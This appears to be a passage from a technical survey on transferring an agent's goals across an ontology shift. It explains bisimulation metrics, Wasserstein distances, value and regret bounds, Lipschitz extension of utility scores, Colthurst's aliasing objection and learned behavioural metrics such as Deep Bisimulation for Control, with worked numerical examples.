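Suppose an AI describes the same events with different features μ, and a matrix M converts them into the human features, so that λ = Mμ. Then the weights MᵀR on μ give the same scores as the weights R on λ. This is another form of U_old(φ(s)). For example, someone who prefers a warmer room is in effect putting a small, equal weight on the energy of every molecule in the air.

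Lang and Forré add that nobody has to write M down. They prove that if a linear translation exists and fits the person's beliefs about their observations, the AI's features can represent every scoring function that the human ones can. If the observations are also varied enough, the person's feedback determines the scores, and one can learn the weights on μ directly. This makes the objection to Viteri's proposal less serious, since nobody has to locate the human's features any more, but somebody still has to know what strengths of μ correspond to the person's beliefs about each observation. Lang and Forré suggest getting both the features and the beliefs from adapted foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current chatbots. In support, they cite interpretability research in which linear maps turn a language model's internal states into features people can recognise. They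 call the proposal preliminary and leave testing it to future work.

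## Bisimulation metrics: measuring how alike two states behave

De Blanc and Viteri both fit a whole map at once by searching for one that makes two sets of predictions agree. An alternative is to measure how similar each new state is to each old one, then choose the map. The measure comes from computer science, where engineers shrink large models by merging bisimilar states, meaning states that behave identically.

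In an MDP, two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to the same groups of bisimilar states. (De Blanc's version compared sensor readings instead of rewards.) The definition is circular, but Givan, Dean and Greig showed how to find the groups step by step. They start with all states in one group, split any group whose members differ in their rewards or in their chances of moving to some group, and repeat until nothing splits. In the four-cell corridor, the first round separates cell 4, which gives the only reward. The second separates cell 3, from which the agent can step into cell 4, and the third separates cell 2 from cell 1, so no two cells are bisimilar. If someone draws a chalk line across cell 4, its two halves stay in one group, provided the agent's moves work the same way from both.

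Exact bisimulation is too strict for models estimated from data. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2004) illustrates this with two states that give no reward themselves but sometimes lead to a state that does. The two states are bisimilar if both lead there with probability 0.5, but not if one of the probabilities changes to 0.500001, even though no agent would care about the difference.

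The same thing happens in a tiny ontology shift. Suppose the old model has two states, g and b, and the agent's actions have no effect. State g gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and b always gives 0. The new model has a state b2 that behaves like b, and a state g2 that gives 1 but falls to b2 with probability 0.01 per step. If g2 never fell, it would be bisimilar to g. Because it can fall, it is bisimilar to neither old state, and this would be true even if the probability were one in a billion. Grouping states by bisimilarity therefore doesn't show that g2 is much more like g than like b.

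### From a verdict to a distance

Ferns and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no answer with a number. Let r(s, a) be the reward for action a in state s, and P(s, a) the probabilities of the next state. The bisimulation metric is

d(s, t) = max_a ( |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ · W(P(s, a), P(t, a); d) )

For each action, the formula adds the difference in immediate reward to the difference in what comes next, discounted by γ, and d is the largest of these sums. The 2004 paper puts adjustable weights on the two terms. The simpler form above follows *Methods for Computing State Similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Castro and colleagues, 2006). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, distances lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9. Two different states can be at distance zero, which happens exactly when they are bisimilar.

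W is the Wasserstein distance, also known as the Kantorovich distance, between two probability distributions. Imagine the first distribution as piles of sand on the states, and the second as holes that need filling. Moving a unit of sand from state u to state v costs d(u, v), and W is the cost of the cheapest way to fill all the holes:

W(P, Q; d) = min_λ Σ_{u,v} λ(u, v) · d(u, v)

Here λ(u, v) is the amount moved from u to v. The amounts leaving u must add up to P(u), and those arriving at v must add up to Q(v). Suppose P puts one half each on states A and B, and Q puts one half each on B and C. The distance is 1 from A to B, 1 from B to C and 1.5 from A to C. If we move A's half to B and B's half to C, the total of amount times distance is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If we leave B's half in place and move A's half straight to C, the total is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. This is the minimum, so W = 0.75.

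The Kullback-Leibler divergence in de Blanc's loss does not depend on how alike the states are. If the agent is certain to end up in cell 4, predicting cell 3 with certainty gets the same infinite penalty as predicting cell 1 with certainty. The Wasserstein distance gives a small penalty for mistaking one state for a similar one, and no penalty for mistaking one half of a chalked cell for the other.

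Since d appears on both sides of its definition, we compute it in rounds. We start with d₀ = 0 for every pair of states and put it into the right-hand side to get d₁, which contains only the differences in immediate reward. Putting d₁ back in gives d₂, which also covers the next step, and so on. Each round multiplies the largest possible error by γ, so the distances approach a single solution, the fixed point, which another round would not change. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, 66 rounds bring the error below 0.01.

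For g and b the rounds give 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, and in the limit 10, the largest possible distance. The distance from g to b2 is also 10. For g and g2 they give 0, 0.009 and 0.025, and the limit follows from the definition. Both states give the same reward. Afterwards g is still g, while g2 is still g2 with probability 0.99 and has become b2 with probability 0.01. Therefore

d(g, g2) = 0.9 · ( 0.99 · d(g, g2) + 0.01 · 10 )

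and d(g, g2) = 0.09/0.109, or about 0.83. The same calculation puts g2 at a distance of about 9.17 from b. The metric thus identifies g as by far the better match.

### How distance limits the gap in value

The main theorem about the metric concerns the optimal value V*, the value of a state under the best policy. Ferns and colleagues proved in 2004 that, for the metric in the form above,

|V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s, t)

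The proof follows value iteration, the standard way to compute V*, which starts with V₀ = 0 for every state. In each round, it computes the immediate reward plus γ times the expected Vₙ of the next state for every action, and takes the highest total as Vₙ₊₁. The distances start at zero too, so the bound holds before the first round.

Now suppose the bound holds after n rounds. For any action, the totals in s and t differ by at most the difference in reward plus γ times the difference in expected Vₙ. To bound the difference in expected Vₙ, consider the way of moving one next-state distribution onto the other that minimises the total of probability times distance dₙ, which is W. Moving a unit of probability from u to v changes the expected Vₙ by at most |Vₙ(u) − Vₙ(v)|. By assumption this is at most dₙ(u, v), so the expected values differ by at most W. The totals for each action therefore differ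 by at most dₙ₊₁(s, t), and so do the highest totals. So the bound holds after every round and in the limit.

The bound is exact for g and g2. Their values are 10 and 1/0.109 (about 9.17), so the gap equals their distance, 0.83. States a small distance apart also have similar rewards, because the second term of the definition is never negative. This matters for carrying a goal over, since two states with similar values can have quite different rewards, as cells 3 and 4 of the corridor do.

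The bound is loose in the corridor. The values of cells 3 and 4 are 9 and 10, a difference of only 1, but the distance between the cells is 1/0.19, or about 5.26, because the metric takes the maximum over actions. If two agents start in these cells and both keep moving right, they meet at the right end after one step and their rewards never differ again. If both alternate between left and right, one collects a reward every second step and the other collects nothing. No sensible agent would alternate like this, but the metric uses the worst sequence of actions. Castro and Precup (2010), in *Using Bisimulation for Policy Transfer in MDPs*, call this "pessimism" and propose less pessimistic variants.

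The theorem also doesn't cover values under an arbitrary policy, as *MICo* (2021) points out. The two halves of a chalked cell are at distance zero, but a policy that stays put in one half and walks away from the other gives them different values. The metric only guarantees that the agent could do equally well from both.

### Small errors and long horizons

The metric was meant to fix brittleness, and it does so with discounting. Ferns and colleagues state in the 2006 paper that the distances then change continuously with a model's rewards and probabilities. If the chance that g2 falls shrinks towards zero, so does the distance between g2 and g.

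Writing the metric differently makes the role of the discount clearer. Once a policy is fixed, an MDP becomes a Markov chain, a process that runs without further choices. *Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) describes the distance between two such chains as an optimal transport problem between whole processes. The problem is to run the two chains side by side, pairing their random moves to minimise the discounted total of reward differences without using knowledge of later moves. For g and g2, the rewards agree until g2 falls and differ by 1 at every step from then on. The fall usually comes late, so discounting gives these differences little weight.

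Without discounting, the metric becomes brittle again. Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance*, study an undiscounted version for Markov chains whose states carry labels instead of rewards. The distance between two states is the smallest probability, over all ways of pairing their moves, that runs from the two states ever show different labels. Suppose g and g2 are labelled "good", and b and b2 "bad". If g2 never falls, its distance from g is 0. If it has any positive probability of falling at each step, it will eventually fall, and the distance jumps to 1. In one of the paper's own examples, an arbitrarily small change raises a distance from 0.05 to 1.

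Fatmi and colleagues also prove that two bisimilar states stay close under small errors exactly when there is a way to pair their runs so that both are certain to reach the same state at the same time. A fast algorithm can check this condition. But runs in two separate models have no states in common, so a state in the old model and its match in the new one can never meet it.

A very patient agent is in nearly the same position. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.999 increases the distance between g and g2 from about 8 per cent of the maximum to about 91 per cent, although g2 is no more likely to fall. The larger distance is appropriate, because such an agent does lose most of its future reward in g2. But a patient agent therefore needs a very accurate new model before the distances are much use to it.

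### The cost of exact distances

Each round of the calculation solves a transport problem for every pair of states and every action. In the 2006 experiments, Ferns and colleagues computed exact distances for a grid world of 36 states but ran out of memory at 100. Estimating the distances from ten sampled next states per state and action used far less memory, and grouping states by these estimates produced values almost as accurate as grouping by the exact distances.

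Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, found a faster exact method by treating the metric as a two-player game on pairs of states. One player chooses actions to make the discounted reward differences as large as possible, and the other chooses how to pair up the next states to keep those differences small. When both play optimally, the result is exactly d, so algorithms for planning against a hostile environment can compute it.

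Pérez tested this on Frozen Lake, a small grid game with holes to avoid. The new method cut the time from 333 seconds to 15 on a 5 by 5 map, and from about 88 minutes to under 7 on a 10 by 10 map. On a 20 by 20 map, which has 400 states and so 160,000 pairs, the new method ran out of memory and the old one reached the two-hour limit. Exact distances are therefore impractical to compute for any realistic world model, and practical systems train neural networks to approximate them.

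### Distances between two models

So far the metric compares states within a single MDP. To compare an old model with a new one, we can treat them as two parts of a larger MDP with no moves between the parts, as we did in the calculation for g and g2.

Castro and Precup computed a policy for a small task, then used distances between that task and a larger one to decide which of the policy's actions an agent should copy in the larger task. The transfer worked better when it included actions that extend over several steps. They also gave guarantees for the transferred policy. According to *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025), these guarantees cover only the old task's optimal policy and reflect the effect of a single step.

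Tao and colleagues define the distance between a state s of model 1 and a state t of model 2 directly:

d₁₂(s, t) = max_a ( |r₁(s, a) − r₂(t, a)| + γ · W(P₁(s, a), P₂(t, a); d₁₂) )

This is the earlier formula, except that the two states come from different models. It requires rewards in the new model, which are often missing in an ontology shift. Only distances between states in different models are needed, so comparing a four-cell corridor with a five-cell one takes 20 distances instead of the 81 for a combined nine-cell model. The value bound still holds, so |V₁*(s) − V₂*(t)| ≤ d₁₂(s, t).

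Earlier work had used similar formulas without proving that they behave like distances. Tao and colleagues prove symmetry, meaning that d₁₂(s, t) = d₂₁(t, s), and a triangle inequality that runs through any state u of a third model:

d₁₂(s, t) ≤ d₁₃(s, u) + d₃₂(u, t)

The proof joins two transport plans, one from model 1 to model 3 and one from model 3 to model 2, into a single plan that is valid but may not be optimal. The triangle inequality is useful for an agent that revises its world model repeatedly. If the agent matches a state through ten revisions, each time at a distance of at most 0.1, the first and last versions of the state are at most 1 apart.

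Identical states should be at distance zero, but states of different models are never strictly identical, so Tao and colleagues instead prove a bound for models that share a set of states. If both models give the same rewards, and the rewards of any two states differ by at most 1, a state's distance from its counterpart is at most γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest share of probability that the two models place differently. If g2 and b2 count as new versions of g and b, that share is 0.01 and the bound is 0.9, fairly close to the actual distance of 0.83.

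In the corridor example, suppose somebody has already put the reward at the right end of the five-cell corridor. With γ = 0.9, the old cells closest to new cells 1 to 5 are cells 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The metric lines the corridors up from the rewarded end, whereas de Blanc's map split the extra cell between old cells 2 and 3. The two right ends are still 2.52 apart, although both have value 10, because an agent that walks to the left wall and back needs fewer steps in the shorter corridor. The metric includes this difference even though the best policy never leaves the right end.

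All these formulas compare an action only with the same action in the other state, which is a problem if the new model has different actions, or if "left" in one room does what "right" does in another. *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms* (Taylor, Precup and Panangaden, 2008) introduces a lax metric that pairs each action in one state with the best-matching action in the other. The distance is the worst of these best matches, checked in both directions. The value bound still holds, and the lax distance is never larger than the original. In a cross-shaped maze with a reward at the centre, going south in the north arm is equivalent to going north in the south arm. The lax metric reduced this maze's 25 states to six or seven groups, close to one for each distance from the centre. In a follow-up paper, *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision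 Processes* (2025), Tao and colleagues extend their distance between models in the same way.

### What a transferred policy can lose

Suppose an agent has a policy π for the old model and a map f from new states to old ones, which is an ontology map without randomness. In a new state t, it does whatever π prescribes for f(t). Its regret is the discounted reward it loses compared with the best policy for the new model. Tao and colleagues prove that the regret is at most

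2/(1 − γ) · max_t d₁₂(f(t), t) + (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) · max_s |V₁*(s) − V₁^π(s)|

The second term measures how far π already fell short in the old model, and it is zero if π was optimal there.

When π is optimal, the first term comes from adding up the possible loss at each step. If a new state t is at distance d from its old counterpart, the long-run worth of any action differs between the two states by at most d. The agent may therefore overrate the action it copies by up to d and underrate the best action by up to d, so it can lose up to 2d on one decision. If it loses that much at every step, the discounted total is 2d/(1 − γ).

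In the small example, f sends g2 to g and b2 to b. The largest distance is 0.83, so the bound is 20 times 0.83, or about 16.5. But rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can lose more than 10, and the bound is uninformative. The true regret is zero because the agent has no choices to make. For the two corridors, with each new cell sent to its closest old one, the bound is about 77, but an agent that keeps heading right loses nothing.

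This is a general weakness. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound falls below the largest possible loss only if every new state lies within 0.5 of its old counterpart. This limit is the same for every discount factor, although distances can reach 10 for γ = 0.9 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. For g2 to be within the limit at γ = 0.9, its chance of falling would have to be below about 0.006 per step.

Tao and colleagues tested their bounds on randomly generated models with 20 states and five actions, where each action could lead to half of the states. They ran 100 trials for each of nine discount factors. The regret bound held throughout, as its proof guarantees, while an earlier measure of similarity between models did not bound the actual regret. Their bounds on the error from merging states were also much tighter than earlier ones.

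An agent that learns its model from experience also has to estimate the probabilities. According to Tao and colleagues, to estimate the distances between two models to within ε, with probability 1 − α, it is enough to observe each action in each state K times, where

K = ln(2/α) · γ² · R² · |S|² / ( 2ε² · (1 − γ)⁴ )

R is the largest difference in reward and |S| is the number of states. For 20 states, γ = 0.9, R = 1, an error of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, K is about 600 million. Far fewer observations may be enough in practice, but the formula can't guarantee that.

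In the follow-up paper, Tao and colleagues ran 100 trials at each of three discount factors. Twice the largest distance, without the division by 1 − γ, was always at least as large as the true regret. For g2, this bound would be 1.65 instead of 16.5. They have not proved the smaller bound, and their random models are a mild test of it, because any action can take the agent to half of the states, so it rarely gets stuck after a bad choice.

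## Using distances to assign values to new states

The distance between an old state and a new one depends on the reward in the new state, which is usually unknown after an ontology shift. The calculations for g2 and the five-cell corridor avoided this problem only because the new rewards were given. When those rewards are known, there is no need to transfer the goal, because the agent can use them to plan in the new model.

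Guessing the new states' rewards and checking the guess with the metric doesn't help, because a wrong guess can pass the check just as the right one does. In the small example, where g always gives reward 1 and b always gives reward 0, suppose we guess the new rewards the wrong way round, with 0 in g2 and 1 in b2. Then b2 is at distance 0 from g, while g2 is 0.83 from b and 9.17 from g. Copying the reward of the nearest old state therefore assigns 0 to g2 and 1 to b2, which matches the guess.

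Leaving out the reward term is worse. The calculation starts with every distance at zero, and without differences in reward nothing raises them, so each new state is equally close to g and to b. Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026) note in *JEPA-Bisim* that a neural network trained this way can minimise its loss by mapping all states to a single point. They still drop the reward term, because they only want a world model that ignores backgrounds and distractors. To keep the internal states spread out, they add a penalty. But they call the difference in reward crucial for transferring policies and approximating values. So without the reward term, the metric needs some other signal to compare in order to carry a goal over.

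### What to compare instead of the missing rewards

The easiest case is a reward that a sensor still delivers, such as the signal from the pressure plate in cell 4. The formula then works unchanged but is barely needed, since an agent that visits a new state can read the reward there. Using this reward assumes that the value lies in the signal, which de Blanc regards as only a proxy.

Another option is to compare observations, which is closer to the original idea of bisimulation. According to *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently* (2024), Larsen and Skou's 1989 theory compared the sequences of labels that two processes produce, and the 2003 adaptation to MDPs introduced rewards. Castro, Panangaden and Precup study a related notion, trace equivalence, under which two states are equivalent if, for every sequence of actions, each observation sequence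 has the same probability from both states.

We can define the metric for the two corridors using observations, setting the immediate difference between two cells to 0 if their sensor readings agree and 1 if they don't, with γ = 0.9. New cells 1 and 2 are then closest to old cells 1 and 2, and new cells 4 and 5 to old cells 3 and 4. The middle cell is 4.74 from both old cell 2 and old cell 3. De Blanc's program found the same arrangement. Computing these distances requires no reward in either model. The two right ends are still 3.84 apart, again because the corridors differ in length.

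Comparing observations assumes that everything of value eventually affects the sensors. Whether that is reasonable depends on the purpose. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, apply the same idea to whole world models. They treat models as interchangeable if the same actions lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities, where an outcome may be an observation, a reward or both. They want to test AI agents in simulations that need little compute, and a simulation can safely omit whatever the agent could never detect, since the agent could never react to it. People who give an agent a goal may well care about things it can't detect, and tampering with its sensors hides more of those things from it.

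The metric can also compare the agent's choices. Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, define a policy similarity metric for states x and y of different environments:

d\*(x, y) = DIST(π\*(x), π\*(y)) + γ · W(P(x), P(y); d\*)

Here π\* is the best policy in each environment, DIST is the difference between the action probabilities it prescribes in the two states, and P gives the next states when the agent follows it. Agarwal and colleagues argue that comparing rewards can be too strict, since the same action may be right in two states with different rewards. It can also be too lenient, since two states may have the same reward but require different actions.

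Under this metric, two states are alike if the agent should do the same thing in both. In the four-cell corridor the best action is "right" everywhere, so all four cells are at distance zero from one another. The metric can carry over the instruction to go right, but not which cell is the goal. *State-Action Similarity-Based Representations for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) reports a related result from a grid world, where the groups formed by this metric were unsuitable for learning the values of actions.

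For actions, the metric does come with a guarantee. Suppose the agent copies, in each new state, the best action from the nearest old state. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the discounted total difference between its action probabilities and those of the best policy is at most (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times the distance from its starting state to the nearest old state. With γ = 0.9, the factor is 19. The total can never exceed 10, so the guarantee is informative only for distances below about 0.53.

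But computing d\* requires the best policy in the new environment, and finding that policy requires the missing reward. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the copying scheme impractical. They instead train a network on environments with known solutions and use it to recognise similar states in unseen ones. *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) notes that every method that compares policies has the same requirement, since an agent must first learn the policies at least partly in both tasks. After an ontology shift, the new model has no solved examples, so of these three signals only observations are available without some prior source of reward.

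### From distances to scores

At the end of his paper, de Blanc suggests another view of the problem, in which programmers write a single model, give utilities to only some of its states, and have the agent generalise to the rest. Distances offer several ways to generalise.

Suppose the old scores are U(g) = 1 and U(b) = 0, and the distance between g and b under some metric is 1.1. There are two new states, s and t. State s is 0.3 from g and 0.9 from b, and state t is 0.8 from g and 0.7 from b.

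| Method | Score of s | Score of t |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the nearest old state | 1 | 0 |
| Average the old scores, weighted by 1/distance | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Let scores differ by no more than the distance | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.7 |

Copying is simple, but a near-tie can decide everything. If t were 0.2 closer to g, its score would jump from 0 to 1.

Averaging avoids the jump, but the result depends on how finely the old model divided the world. If the old model had ten copies of b instead of one, each at distance 0.9 from s, they would outweigh g and lower the score of s from 0.75 to 0.23, even though neither s nor what anyone wants had changed.

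The last row of the table follows from a rule about pairs of states:

|U(s) − U(o)| ≤ d(s, o) for every old state o

Since s is 0.3 from g, its score must be at least 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Since it is 0.9 from b, it can score at most 0 + 0.9 = 0.9. Copying g's score of 1 therefore breaks the rule, because s would differ from b by 1 at a distance of 0.9. For t, the same steps give a score of at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and at most 0.7, so copying b's score of 0 also breaks the rule. Extra copies of b don't change either range.

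In general, the lowest and highest scores allowed are

U_low(s) = max_o ( U(o) − d(s, o) )
U_high(s) = min_o ( U(o) + d(s, o) )

These are the McShane–Whitney formulas. *Robust Pair–Restricted Lipschitz Regression with Global–Local Transfer* (Sanjuan, Sánchez Pérez and Arnau, 2026) explains that both formulas leave the old scores unchanged and obey the rule for every pair of states, including new ones. Any other scoring that does both lies between them. A mix, such as 30 per cent of U_low plus 70 per cent of U_high, is also allowed if the proportions are the same for every state. Picking each new state's score separately from its range could break the rule between two new states.

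The gap between the two formulas is at most twice the distance to the nearest old state, and a smaller gap means that the old scores constrain the new state's value more tightly. The gap is 0.2 for s and 0.5 for t. An agent could act on scores with small gaps and ask a person about the others, as Arbital recommends for doubtful cases such as carbon-14. Copying the nearest old state's score would not show the agent which scores are doubtful.

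Calabuig, Falciani and Sánchez-Pérez (2019) point out in *Dreaming machine learning* that the formulas depend on the triangle inequality. Suppose a distance that violates it put s at 0.3 from g and 0.4 from b, although g and b are 1.1 apart. The score of s would have to be at least 0.7 and at most 0.4, which is impossible. The triangle inequality that Tao and colleagues proved for distances between models therefore has a practical use.

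The old scores must obey the rule too. If g and b were only 0.8 apart, their scores would differ by more than the rule allows, and someone would have to stretch the distances by at least a quarter or change the scores. Sanjuan and colleagues change the scores, fitting new ones to noisy data by balancing accuracy against smoothness. They prove that a penalty on the absolute size of each change can leave the original scores intact if smoothness has a low enough weight. The popular Huber penalty, which squares small changes, flattens the scores somewhat even if they already obeyed the rule. This flattening is harmless when the scores are measurements, but it changes the goal if programmers meant their scores exactly.

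Calabuig and colleagues use the lower formula to extend a reward function from known states to new ones in a reinforcement learner for financial markets. *Extending graph metrics to hyperspaces of vertex sets* (2026) describes a learner that scores untried actions from the rewards it has already observed. When it executes one, it observes the actual reward and can correct its estimate. An agent with a transferred utility function gets no such correction, and it seeks the states with the highest scores, including any scored too high by mistake. This favours U_low, which never gives a new state a higher value than the old scores require.

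### Which metrics keep which functions smooth

Whether two states' scores differ by no more than the distance between them depends on the metric and on what is being scored. Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro (2021) worked this out for several metrics in *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning*. They call a function Lipschitz continuous if its values in two states never differ by more than some constant times the distance between them. They consider action values as well as state values. Q\*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards, and Q^π(s, a) is the value of taking a and then following policy π.

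| Distance | What it guarantees to be smooth |
|---|---|
| Every state is at distance 1 from every other | Every bounded function |
| Every state is at distance 0 from every other | Only constant functions |
| Bisimulation metric | Q\*, and so V\* |
| On-policy metric for π | Q^π, and so V^π |
| Lax bisimulation metric | V\*, but not Q\* |
| Largest difference in action value under any policy | Q^π for every policy π |
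| Groups of states with roughly equal values or rewards | Nothing |

The top two rows show the trade-off. If every state is far from every other, any scoring is smooth, but one state's score gives no information about another's. If all distances are zero, one score determines all the others, but only a goal that scores all states equally is smooth.

The lax metric does not preserve Q\* because it lets different actions match. In the cross-shaped maze, it can put a cell in the north arm at distance zero from one in the south arm. The two cells have the same value, but moving south takes the agent toward the reward in one and away from it in the other.

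Le Lan and colleagues tested the copying method on 100 random MDPs with 200 states and five actions. They hid the optimal values of some states and filled each gap with the value of the nearest known state. The lax metric gave the smallest errors for V\*, but it could not generalise Q\*. The ordinary bisimulation metric could be used for both but performed rather poorly because of its pessimism. Yes-or-no bisimilarity did badly because it matched most states with no other state.

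These results support copying values between similar states, but they don't address the missing reward, because the experimenters computed the distances from complete models that included the rewards of the states with hidden values. The copied values were also forecasts of reward within one world. An agent that received those forecasts as its rewards in a new world could end up waiting at a locked door.

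### Why the smoothness rule is a value judgement

The bounded-difference rule is a theorem for V\* when the bisimulation metric is built on rewards, because the metric already includes differences in reward. If the metric uses observations instead, the theorem still covers goals that depend only on observations, provided the scale is right. For a utility function about the world itself, the rule is an assumption about what people want.

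If no available test can distinguish a painting from a forgery, every action gives the same observations with either, so the distance between them is zero and the rule forces their scores to be equal. A collector who wants the original would disagree, without being mistaken about how the two objects behave. For a chalk line across cell 4, equal scores are what we want. The distance is zero in both cases, so someone who knows which differences matter has to decide whether to apply the rule.

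The scale of the distance is also a choice, as the adjustable weights in the original metric of Ferns and colleagues show. Doubling all distances widens the range for s from 0.7–0.9 to 0.4–1.6. Someone therefore has to decide how much a score may change per unit of distance, and there is no natural answer for a distance between observations.

A large distance, however, is no evidence that two states differ in value. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) gives an example of two states with the same optimal value whose bisimulation distance can be arbitrarily large. For instance, action a might give a reward of K in one state and nothing in the other, while action b does the reverse. Both states are worth the same to an agent that chooses well, but they are at least K apart. The bounded-difference rule handles this correctly, because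 a large distance only widens the range of permitted scores.

### Ten positions become a hundred

Thomas Colthurst (2013) raised the best-known objection to copying scores through a map. In his example, an agent believes the world is a line with ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and wants to get to the high end, so U(x) = x. It then discovers that the line has a hundred positions, numbered 0 to 99. The obvious map divides by ten and rounds down, so position 47 corresponds to old position 4.

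The copied utility rises in steps. Positions 40 to 49 all score 4, and position 50 scores 5. Once the agent reaches position 90, it has the top score of 9 and no reason to walk the last nine positions. Colthurst compares this to aliasing in signal processing, where representing something smooth too coarsely gives a jagged result. He thinks the agent really wants a smooth function such as x/10.

Standard engineering methods for smoothing a signal require states that fit naturally into a space of numbers, which many ontologies don't have. Colthurst instead proposes "Bayesian anti-aliasing". The designer defines a prior that gives more plausible utility functions higher probability. The agent then adopts the most probable function for which the scores of the new positions that make up each old position x average U(x). Strictly, x/10 fails this test, since positions 0 to 9 would average 0.45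 instead of 0. Subtracting 0.45 from every score fixes this without changing what the agent prefers.

Colthurst suggests three things that the prior might favour:

- Smoothness: if the agent's actions easily take it from one state to another, the two should have similar scores.
- Symmetry: if exchanging some states leaves the effects of all actions unchanged, the exchange should leave the scores unchanged too.
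- Simplicity: a short, fast computer program should be able to calculate the scores.

His smoothness concerns states that are easy to move between, whereas that of a bisimulation metric concerns states that behave alike. A vase on the edge of a table and the same vase in pieces are one push apart, but their futures are very different.

On this line, the bounded-difference rule comes close to Colthurst's answer. Suppose each old position sits in the middle of its ten new ones, and each step between new positions adds 0.1 to the distance. Neighbouring old positions are then 1 apart and their scores differ by 1, the most the rule allows, so every new position x from 5 to 94 must score exactly x/10 − 0.45. Beyond the last midpoint, the rule allows a range of scores, and position 99 may score anything from 8.55 to 9.45. With the highest permitted scores, the agent walks to the end. With the lowest,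 which seemed the cautious choice, it stops at position 94 or 95. The rule can fill in scores between old states, but it cannot determine whether scores keep rising past the last one. A prior that favours simple functions can, because a straight line is simpler than one that bends near the end.

A reader replied to Colthurst that de Blanc's map is random, so the new score is an average and need not jump. As the agent moves along the line, the map can gradually shift probability from one old position to the next. This is true, but an average of old scores can never exceed 9. For the score to keep rising up to position 99, it must be below 9 at position 90. The map must therefore assign position 90 some probability of being old position 8 or lower, although it lies inside old position 9. The map is then no longer an accurate translation, because it also contains a judgement about which positions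 are better.

Colthurst would rather treat the map between ontologies separately from the prior over utility functions. He thinks the evidence for a new ontology usually supplies the map, as special relativity did when it both limited relative velocities to the speed of light and gave the rule for adding them. He calls the prior the agent's "meta-preferences", and admits that the name doesn't explain how to construct them. In his example, a robot is risk-averse about a resource X, so it prefers a guaranteed amount of X to an even chance of twice as much. If the robot discovers a new resource Y, only its meta-preferences, or knowledge of how far Y can substitute for X, could make it risk-averse about Y. Colthurst sees no predetermined right answer, and he holds the designer responsible for supplying good meta-preferences along with the original goal.

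## Learning similarity metrics from experience

Because exact distances are impractical to compute for large models, researchers have trained neural networks to place observations that behave alike close together. The network, called an encoder, turns an observation x into a code z(x), typically a list of 50 or 100 numbers. If training succeeds, the distance between two codes equals the behavioural distance between the two observations. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) calls this property an isometric embedding.

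Nobody can supply the correct distances, so the training program has to estimate its own targets. It usually starts from the on-policy metric, which follows a single policy π instead of taking the maximum over actions:

d_π(x, y) = |r_π(x) − r_π(y)| + γ · W(P_π(x), P_π(y); d_π)

Here r_π(x) is the expected reward when the agent follows π in x, and P_π(x) gives the probabilities of the next state. A maximum over actions is hard to compute when actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints, and it makes the metric pessimistic. The on-policy metric avoids both problems, and it limits the gap in V^π rather than in V\*. The program computes a target for a pair of observations by putting the current distances between codes into the right-hand side, then adjusts the encoder to move the distance between the pair's codes towards that target. This repeats the rounds of the exact calculation,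 but each round corrects only a sample of pairs, and only approximately.

### Deep Bisimulation for Control

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, introduced Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), which trains such an encoder and a policy together. For two recorded steps i and j, the encoder's loss is

( ‖z_i − z_j‖₁ − |r_i − r_j| − γ · W₂(P̂(z_i, a_i), P̂(z_j, a_j)) )²

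The first term adds up the absolute differences between the entries of the two codes. P̂ is a dynamics model, trained alongside the encoder, that predicts the next code from the current code and action. The reward difference and the W₂ term together form the target, which the program treats as a fixed number during each update.

The main shortcut is in W₂. An ordinary Wasserstein distance would require solving a transport problem for every pair. DBC's dynamics model always predicts a Gaussian, or bell curve, with a centre μ and a spread σ for each entry of the next code. For Gaussians, a variant of the Wasserstein distance has a simple formula:

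W₂² = ‖μ_i − μ_j‖² + ‖σ_i − σ_j‖²

Suppose two steps gave rewards of 1 and 0.5, and the predicted next codes have centres 3 apart and spreads 4 apart. Then W₂ = 5, and with γ = 0.9 the target is 0.5 + 4.5 = 5. If the two codes are currently 4 apart, the loss is 1, and the update moves them further apart.

This shortcut is inaccurate when the next state could be either very good or very bad, because a single bell curve blurs the two outcomes together. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, also point out that DBC uses one distance between codes and a different one inside W₂. The existing proofs that a unique metric exists do not cover this combination.

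Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on nine simulated robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard benchmark, with only camera images as input. The background behind the robot was plain, moving coloured circles or natural video. On plain backgrounds, a method that learns to reconstruct the image generally did best. With video backgrounds, DBC did substantially better than the other methods. A network trained to reconstruct the image must store the background, whereas DBC can discard whatever has no effect on reward.

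In a second test, a simulated car with five cameras drove on a highway among 20 other vehicles. With DBC it covered 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learned directly from the images, and 107 for DeepMDP, which learns codes by predicting rewards and next codes. However, the DBC car crashed harder than the DeepMDP car, with an average impact of 2,673 against 1,958.

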